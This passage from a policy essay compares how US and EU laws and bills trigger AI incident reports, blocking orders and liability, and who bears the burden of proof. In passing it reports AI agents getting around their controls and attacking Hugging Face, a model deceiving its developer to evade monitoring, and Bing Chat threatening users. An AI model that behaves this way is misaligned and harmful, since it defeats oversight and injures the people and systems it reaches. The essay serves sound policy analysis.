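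The university team's early figures implied a 24 percent chance that the chatbot triples the risk of hospital admission. That might be enough under the FTC's reading, because the injuries would be serious and numerous, but it probably would not be under the Eleventh Circuit's. The 65 percent chance from all the evidence together could satisfy the Eleventh Circuit's reading. There is also a second probability to argue about, because the FTC's lawyers must prove their case by a preponderance of the evidence. They have to show that it is more likely than not that substantial injury is *likely*.

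The FTC has an easier route if the developer advertised the chatbot as safe for medical questions. To establish deception, the FTC must show that a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to their decisions, but it does not have to prove that anyone was injured. It also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. Eight bad answers in 200 conversations are quite good evidence that "safe for medical questions" is untrue, even though they are weak evidence of hospital admissions. A developer could avoid this route by not making such claims.

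### What the states count as an incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the most powerful ones) to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

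- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or tampering with or theft of them, if death or bodily injury results
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

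A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Under this definition, the attack on Hugging Face was probably not a critical safety incident unless the fourth item covers it. The attack caused no known deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. OpenAI's agents did get around their controls, but it is arguable whether they deceived anyone. The fourth item also excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it, which seems sensible because researchers should be able to provoke bad behavior without filing a report each time. But OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, so whether the exclusion applies would depend on how broadly a court described the test's purpose.

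New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The difference could have mattered after July 5, when OpenAI's staff found agents in control of its package store, six days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If the law had required companies to report near misses, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 8, before the attack, and a 15-day deadline on July 20, after it.

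The *Great American AI Act*, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, did not require actual harm in its definition of a critical safety incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York definitions do require it for most kinds of incident. The federal definition would have made it easier to report what happened on July 5, but it left out the scenario in which a model deceives its developer. The best definition would include that scenario and not require actual harm.

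The draft also dropped the state laws' condition that a catastrophe must arise from a "single incident". That condition excludes harm that builds up slowly. The hypothetical chatbot with a billion users causes 5,000 extra injuries a year, a hundred times the 50-person threshold, but never in one incident, so California could receive no report under SB 53 even if it had perfect evidence of the harm.

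Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as a measure on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. These audits take place whether or not anything has gone wrong, so they can find problems that fall outside the definition of an incident.

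SB 53 gives no official the power to order a model off the market. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to report an incident. A developer that reports a severe incident as the law requires could therefore keep selling the model.

### Who could block a model

Congress is considering stronger powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

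The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of these laws and bills. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original version on July 23, 2026. That version already let the government suspend a model's "development or deployment", according to Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version. The bill relies on independent verification organizations to assess developers, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Without a standard, a regulator and a developer who agree on the test results may still disagree about whether the model is dangerous enough to stop.

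Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would again do the testing. The regulator could stop a release by withholding approval, without having to prove harm. Hashim and colleagues write that the act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and would also get emergency powers, which Jacobs described as a way to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan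 AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The announcement also promises "due process" but doesn't describe an appeals process.

The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately after the draft became law, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months later. The Secretary could therefore halt a model before the embedded evaluators who are supposed to supply the evidence are in place. The first emergency order might have to rest on the developer's own tests or on an incident.

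A company could probably challenge a blocking order in court under any of these three proposals. The court would apply the usual deferential review unless the final text required a different kind.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, which leaked in October, would have a judge decide whether the government could block a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could do so only if a catastrophe was both foreseeable and imminent and would cause over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would have to report such a danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

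Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would then have to make a detailed case to a federal court, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. An order could halt a model for 45 days, according to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*.

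One good reason to involve a judge is that a government could use a blocking power against a company it disliked. Hashim himself thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's experience of being targeted by the executive branch. But a judge who did not have to defer to the authority would have to learn the science quickly from two opposing sides, while the developer held much of the evidence. The judge would be unlikely to assess a pathogen test better than the people who ran it.

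Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft tells the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from failing to block it. This is slightly unfair, because the court could not act at all without finding a risk of catastrophe. But once the risk passes the minimum, the draft gives no weight to how far it passes it. Suppose a mistaken 45-day halt would cost $200 million:

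| Harm if the court wrongly leaves the model available | Probability that justifies a halt |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 17% |
| $100 billion | 0.2% |

Under the draft's $1 billion minimum, these two cases would get the same treatment unless the judge chose to distinguish them. If judges also read "imminent risk" to mean that a catastrophe is more likely than not, both thresholds would be 50 percent. That is much too high for a temporary order, whose main advantage is that it can be lifted.

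Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a lower trigger. It says the government should be able to block or deter models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", even if that harm is not imminent. After criticism of the draft, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that its language on overriding state laws was not precise enough and that the company would revise it.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in September that would let the government block certain models "judged unsafe", with a right to challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have.

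Lawmakers from both parties have also introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it deems capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. That trigger depends on a system's capability rather than its propensity to cause harm, so it could apply to a model that refuses every dangerous request in ordinary use. Capability is a good reason to require stronger safeguards, but a shutdown trigger based on it could cover many leading models at once and leave the department to choose which ones to shut down.

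### The triggers side by side

For the proposals in Congress, the table uses descriptions by their sponsors or by journalists where these are the clearest account of the trigger.

| Action | Trigger words | Evidence required | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU incident report, high-risk systems | Causal link or its "reasonable likelihood" | Some evidence of cause, or suspicion after a death; no number | The provider |
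| EU scientific alert | "Reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk" | Facts and reasons; no number | The scientific panel |
| EU information request | "Necessary" to assess compliance | None about harm | The developer |
| EU evaluation | Information "insufficient", or a systemic risk to investigate | No standard of proof | The AI Office or its experts, with access from the developer |
| EU mitigation of a systemic risk | "Serious and substantiated concern" | An evaluation that supports the concern | The AI Office |
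| EU restriction or withdrawal | "Necessary and appropriate" | No separate standard, but it must be proportionate | The Commission |
| FTC written questions | None | None about harm | The companies questioned |
| FTC complaint | "Reason to believe" | No number | FTC staff |
| FTC finding of unfairness | "Causes or is likely to cause substantial injury" | Preponderance, including on avoidability and benefits | FTC staff |
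| California incident report | "Critical safety incident" | Actual harm, or deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act block (bill) | A "dangerous" model, in Hashim and colleagues' summary | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standard | Independent organizations |
| MONITOR Act approval (bill) | Release of an advanced model | Enough to obtain approval | The developer and independent organizations |
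| SAFE AI Act emergency halt (draft) | "Serious and immediate danger", in Jacobs's words | Evidence of that danger | Government evaluators, once they are in place |
| Anthropic's draft, court order | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A detailed case that persuades a judge "without deference" | The Commerce Department |

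## Who should bear the burden of proof

Most of these triggers describe what somebody has to show, but not who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Lawmakers can require the regulator to prove harm or the developer to prove safety. They can also place the burden on the regulator first, then shift it to the developer once the regulator has shown something the law specifies in advance. The choice matters a great deal for AI because the developer usually holds the best evidence and may prefer to keep it private.

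### The regulator proves harm

The best reason to put the burden of proof on the regulator is that nobody can rule out every way in which a new product might hurt people. If suspicion were enough, officials could stop any product they disliked, and the public would lose its benefits without anyone having shown a danger. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots*, a free-market framework for AI policy, would have regulators first show that a problem exists and that it is "substantial and typically systemic". A few isolated examples would not be enough.

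Critics of California's SB 1047 made a similar argument in 2024. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the bill as covering models that took more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations and $100 million of computing to train. Developers would have had to submit plans for preventing "critical harms", meaning certain kinds of mass casualties or damage above $500 million. They would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, and the state's attorney general could have sued them if they failed to do so and harm followed.

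Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She also pointed out that there were not yet standardized tests a developer could use to determine whether its model was capable of critical harm.

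NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which several industry groups and think tanks signed, called the harms "entirely theoretical" and the damage to California's economy "all too real". But the bill had not taken effect, so the economic damage was also a prediction. The signatories wanted the bill's supporters to show harm that had already occurred, a standard their own claim did not meet.

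Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill targeted models by size and cost instead of by how people used them. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", but he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. These positions are compatible only if something short of a catastrophe, such as a test result or a near miss, can count as evidence. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd" in a California State Senate press release responding to the veto.

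The demand for evidence would have been more persuasive if SB 1047 had been a ban. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) points out that the bill had no licensing regime. A developer could have trained its model without asking permission.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, such as a ban on some uses. But it is a reason to adopt process rules, such as requirements to register models, commission outside risk assessments or report incidents, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

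Evidence of harm may never appear unless rules require companies to document it. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft never published a report explaining why. They also quote legal advice warning companies that if engineers raise safety concerns in emails, an opposing lawyer could use those emails in court. A regulator that has to prove harm before it can ask questions may therefore lack the documents it needs because nobody wrote them.

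On this view, the objection that SB 1047 lacked evidence was weak against the safety plans it required and stronger against its other duties. Lofgren worried, for example, that businesses would not build on a model if its developer had to be able to switch it off. That is a substantive drawback, and both sides should have estimated it better.

Later calls for evidence-based policy differ less from this than they might seem to. Martin Casado, a technology investor, argued in December 2024 that lawmakers should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. That is the right quantity to consider, but somebody has to measure it. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who criticize SB 1047's trigger, think reducing uncertainty about the risks is arguably the main task of frontier AI regulation for now. The main remaining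 disagreement about process rules is over their cost. Casper and colleagues call the downside of mistakenly requiring a company to register "practically negligible", which is plausible for filing a form but less so for an outside risk assessment.

### Do the tobacco and fossil-fuel comparisons hold?

Casper and colleagues print three quotations with the topic removed and ask readers to guess the source of each. One comes from the cancer doctor who opposed action on smoking in 1965, one from a separate letter about SB 1047 that Lofgren and other members of Congress sent to Newsom in 2024, and one from a 1990 paper against climate action. The quotations sound alike, but the same statement can be reasonable or unreasonable depending on what people know at the time.

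By 1965 the evidence against smoking was overwhelming. That year Hill reported that heavy smokers died of lung cancer at about 32 times the rate of non-smokers, and the U.S. Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes the disease in men. In August 2024, nobody had comparable evidence on AI and mass casualties. The tobacco case shows that people may keep demanding proof after they have it, but it doesn't show that a regulator should act when proof is thin.

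Climate change is a closer match, because scientists predicted much of the damage before they could observe it, and waiting for the evidence made the damage harder to prevent. But those scientists had well-tested physics and decades of carbon dioxide measurements. AI researchers have no theory that predicts the behavior of a more capable model nearly as well.

The comparison is strongest on who has the evidence. Tobacco and oil companies stressed uncertainty in public while their internal research pointed to danger. AI developers also know much more than outsiders, and OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack left out most of the earlier warnings. But OpenAI and Anthropic did disclose their break-ins, and Anthropic searched for incidents its victims had not noticed.

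Casper and colleagues also report that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. Readers should have been told about those ties, but they do not make the article's argument wrong.

The risks of AI have become harder to dismiss as theoretical. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international scientific review, major developers released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They did this even though there is still no known case of a model causing mass casualties. By treating a model as dangerous when they could not show it was safe, the developers in effect put the burden of proof on themselves.

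### The developer proves safety

American drug law has put the burden of proof on companies for decades. Under a 1938 law, a company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug after a waiting period if the agency did not object. Congress changed this in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. A company now needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a new drug, and it must show that the drug is safe and, through adequate and well-controlled studies, that it works.

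The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put most of the burden of proof on the regulator, the EPA. The law left roughly 62,000 existing chemicals on the market. Companies had to notify the EPA about new chemicals but did not have to run safety tests first. To order tests, the EPA generally needed evidence that a chemical might be dangerous or that people were exposed to a lot of it. Over three decades, it required tests on only about 200 of the existing chemicals. In 1991, a federal appeals court threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban, partly because the agency had not shown that the ban was the "least burdensome" way to control the risk.

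Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. The EPA can now order many tests without first finding a risk, and it no longer has to choose the least burdensome restriction.

| Product | What happens if nobody produces evidence |
|---|---|
| New drug, 1938–1962 | The company can sell it after a waiting period |
| New drug since 1962 | The company cannot sell it |
| New chemical, 1976–2016 | The company can usually make it after 90 days |
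| New chemical since 2016 | The company must wait for the EPA to make a finding |
| Existing chemical since 2016 | It stays on the market, but the EPA can order tests |

This history supports Casper and colleagues' argument better than the history of tobacco does. Before 2016 the EPA often could not get evidence of a risk unless it already had some. Drug companies ran thousands of clinical trials, largely because they could not sell their drugs without them. This contrast is the best argument for making AI developers prove their systems are safe. They know the product, can test it cheaply, and will produce evidence if their revenue depends on it.

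What would a developer submit? In industries such as nuclear power, the usual answer is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim, breaks the claim into smaller ones, and attaches evidence to each. Here is a simple one for the claim that the medication chatbot will put fewer than five extra patients in hospital a month, assuming a million conversations about medication:

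| Supporting claim | Evidence | Patients affected per month |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives bad advice in 0.65% of conversations | Tests weighted to match real use | 6,500 |
| A filter blocks 90% of the bad advice | Tests with the filter on | 650 |
| 2% of patients follow what gets through | A study of users | 13 |
| One in ten of those goes to hospital | Medical records | 1.3 |

The format shows a reviewer where the argument could fail. If the filter blocks only half of the bad advice, the last figure rises to 6.5 and the claim fails. The format also discourages overconfidence, because a reviewer who is 90 percent sure of each of the four claims should be only about 66 percent sure that all four are true, if errors in the claims are independent.

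A safety case can still become a way to justify a decision already made. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found a similar failure in Japan's nuclear industry, where formal compliance procedures encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts before the Fukushima disaster. Reviewers should therefore be independent of the developer and have time to look for reasons the argument is wrong.

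Critics of this approach point out that no number of tests can show that a chatbot will never give bad advice. They are right, and even showing that it does so less than once in a million conversations would take about three million test conversations without a failure. But drug law does not demand such proof. The FDA asks whether a drug's benefits outweigh its known risks, and it approved Vioxx, which later turned out to cause heart attacks. An AI law would need to state how safe a system must be, because otherwise officials could reject any system.

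Cost is a more serious problem. A $2 million safety case would take half of a small developer's $4 million revenue, but only 0.05 percent of a large one's $4 billion. SB 1047 tried to spare small firms by covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that such thresholds miss capable models that are cheap to train, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, which outperformed many larger models at coding. They would instead cover companies that spend a lot on AI research. That also protects small firms, but it does not address Newsom's worry that a small, specialized model could be just as dangerous. Any exemption based on the size of the model or the company will leave out some dangerous models.

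People also lose when a useful product arrives late. In the decade after 1962, far fewer new drugs reached the American market each year than before. The economist Sam Peltzman blamed the new law, while others replied that the decline had started earlier. A patient who dies waiting for a drug is much harder to identify than one killed by a drug, so an agency has more reason to fear approving too much than too little. Delay would be especially harmful with AI products, because a ten-month review would take up most of the 16 months that the chatbot in the earlier example spends on the market.

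These objections are strong against requiring approval for every chatbot, but much weaker for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon or an open-weight release that nobody can recall. In those cases, a mistake would do far more harm than a few months' delay. Drug law also offers a compromise for less dangerous products. Companies test drugs on small groups before larger ones, and a developer could likewise release a model to 10,000 users, publish what happened, and then expand.

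### The burden moves after a stated showing

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired toward a third, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Both had been careless, but Summers could not show whose pellet it was. Each hunter was 50 percent likely to be responsible, so under the ordinary rule Summers would have lost against both. The California Supreme Court instead made each hunter prove that the pellet was not his. Neither could, so the court held both liable.

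The American Law Institute states the modern rule in section 28(b) of its draft Restatement. The burden of proof on causation, covering both production and persuasion, shifts if the injured person:

- sues everyone who might be responsible
- proves that each of them wrongfully exposed her to a risk
- proves that at least one of them caused her harm
- cannot reasonably be expected to prove which one

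One of its examples has two invented chemicals, brion and choron, each of which multiplies the risk of a disease by ten. If their effects simply add up, for every background case there are nine extra cases from brion and nine from choron. The chance that brion caused a given case is therefore 9/19, or 47 percent, and the chance for choron is the same. Because neither passes 50 percent, both manufacturers would escape liability without the shift in the burden of proof, even though the chance that one of the two chemicals was responsible is 95 percent.

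The rule would help a patient who used two chatbots if both wrongly told her to stop taking her tablets and she could prove that one of them persuaded her. It would not help a patient who might have stopped anyway, because she cannot show that anyone's wrongful conduct caused her harm. Most of the chatbot cases described earlier have this problem.

The two hunters knew no more than Summers did about whose pellet hit him, so the court shifted the burden of proof to them mainly because they had been careless and he was innocent. The stronger reason for shifting it to an AI developer is that the developer has the logs.

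The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a new product liability law, relies on that reason. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. National Law Review quotes its explanation that manufacturers "are better informed than the injured person". A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the Directive makes this easier in several ways:

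1. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
2. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
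3. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is "of a kind typically consistent" with it.
4. If she still faces excessive difficulties because the case is technically complex, she has to show only that a defect or a causal link is "likely", and the court presumes it.

The manufacturer can rebut every presumption. The fourth might add little in the United States, where "more likely than not" is already the ordinary civil standard, but it could matter much more in continental Europe, where a judge formally has to be convinced.

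EU courts had been moving this way for years. According to Mondaq's *Defective by design*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that a pacemaker could count as defective if it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, even if nobody had shown that the patient's own device was faulty. In 2017 the court let national judges infer that a vaccine had caused harm, even without scientific consensus, if the indirect evidence was serious, specific and consistent. Under the reasoning of the 2015 ruling, a claimant could cite a 4 percent failure rate in tests as evidence that a chatbot is defective, if that rate is well above what users are entitled to expect.

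The main risk is that presumptions will make developers pay for harm they did not cause. If a defective chatbot raised the risk of hospital admission by a fifth, about 83 percent of the admitted users would have gone to hospital anyway. All the admitted users could invoke the presumption, because their injuries look the same. The developer could rebut the presumption with the study, or with a log in which a patient wrote that she had already quit. But the Directive doesn't specify how strong a rebuttal has to be, so national courts will have to decide.

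The disclosure rule covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a developer that never kept logs might have nothing to disclose. A law that relies on logs should therefore require developers to keep them, with limits that protect users' privacy.

The Directive would not have helped Hugging Face after the July break-in, because it compensates only individuals and does not cover data used for professional purposes. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, which could exclude much of the harm during testing.

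The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but formally withdrew it on October 6, 2025 (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*). In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the EU lawmaker Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament, where Socialists asked for the proposal back and a Green member wanted liability to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly regulates companies and does not give an injured person a general right to compensation.

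### Liability without proof of a defect

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless or that the model had a defect. To qualify, the harm would have to reach 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure.

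The institute compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, where the law has long applied strict liability. Its best argument is that victims cannot prove negligence when the developer keeps its training and safety decisions secret. A developer that expects to pay for any catastrophe also has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of.

The bill counts harm over any 12-month period as well as in a single event, so it could cover the chatbot that injures 5,000 extra people a year if at least 500 of those injuries are serious. But victims would still have to prove that the chatbot caused their injuries. The probability that it did is 4.8 percent for each injured user, so individual claims would probably fail even though the total harm was clear. The bill also lets an attorney general seek civil penalties, which may be the more realistic remedy.

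NetChoice argued against SB 1047 that developers cannot control what users do and that the law should punish the people who misuse a model. Lofgren predicted that developers would stop releasing open models if they were held responsible for misuse. These objections to earlier liability proposals also apply to the institute's bill, because it makes a developer liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes from an open-weight model. Its supporters can reply that liability will not deter people who cannot pay for the damage from a catastrophe, whereas the developer can test the model before release.

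That reply has a limit, because a developer may not be able to pay either. A company worth $10 billion that risks causing $100 billion of damage stands to lose only a tenth of what it could cost others. Nuclear power has the same problem. Kierans and colleagues describe how a 1957 American law caps liability for a nuclear accident at the insurance available to the industry. Victims get paid quickly, but nobody pays for damage above the cap. Strict liability therefore cannot replace a regulator's power to stop a release when the possible damage exceeds what the company could pay.

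Some of the pressure for liability now comes from Congress and even from the AI industry. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by U.S. senators from both parties to make developers and users civilly and criminally liable for misuse of advanced models.

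### One file under three rules

Suppose the regulator has only two pieces of evidence about the medication chatbot: it failed 4 percent of its tests, and doctors have reported that two patients who used it stopped taking their tablets and went to hospital. The developer has the chatbot's logs but has not shared them.

The regulator starts with a 10 percent probability that the chatbot is harmful. If a harmful chatbot is three times as likely as a harmless one to produce the test result, and one and a half times as likely to lead to the two reports, the probability rises to 33 percent. The test result alone would raise it to 25 percent, so the reports add little. The Competitive Enterprise Institute is right that a couple of isolated cases prove very little about a product with millions of users.

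| Rule | Who wins if nobody produces more evidence |
|---|---|
| The regulator must show that harm is more likely than not | The developer, and the chatbot stays as it is |
| The developer must prove safety before offering medical advice | The regulator, and the chatbot cannot discuss medication |
| The burden shifts once the chatbot fails a realistic test and doctors report related injuries | The regulator, and the developer must add a filter |

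The standard of proof can change these results as much as the burden does. If the regulator had to show only a 20 percent chance of harm to require a filter, it would win under the first rule too. If the developer had to show only that its chatbot was more likely than not to be safe, it could cite the regulator's own evidence, which leaves a 67 percent chance that the chatbot is harmless. A law that puts the burden on developers therefore has to demand more than a preponderance of the evidence, or specify which tests they must pass.

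Under the first rule, the developer also has a strong incentive to withhold its logs. A regulator can treat that refusal as evidence of harm, but the strength of the evidence depends on the law. If a developer with a harmful chatbot would withhold its logs 80 percent of the time, and one with a harmless chatbot only 20 percent of the time, withholding them raises the probability of harm from 33 to 67 percent. If developers with harmless chatbots would also withhold them 60 percent of the time, to protect privacy or trade secrets, the probability rises only to 40 percent. When the law protects confidential information and orders disclosure, developers have fewer innocent reasons to refuse.

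Shifting the burden seems the best of the three rules when the regulator wants to require a filter. The regulator has to find something before it can demand an answer, and the developer can then settle the question with evidence that only it has. The trigger should require the failed test as well as the reports, because any popular chatbot will have two users in hospital by coincidence. For a withdrawal, the regulator should have to get the logs and prove its case, because a developer's silence would be a poor reason to take the chatbot away from everyone it helps.

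The burden of proof would matter much less if the two incidents were break-ins by an AI agent and the victims' own records showed each step. The regulator could then prove harm without the developer's help and require better isolation under any of the three rules.
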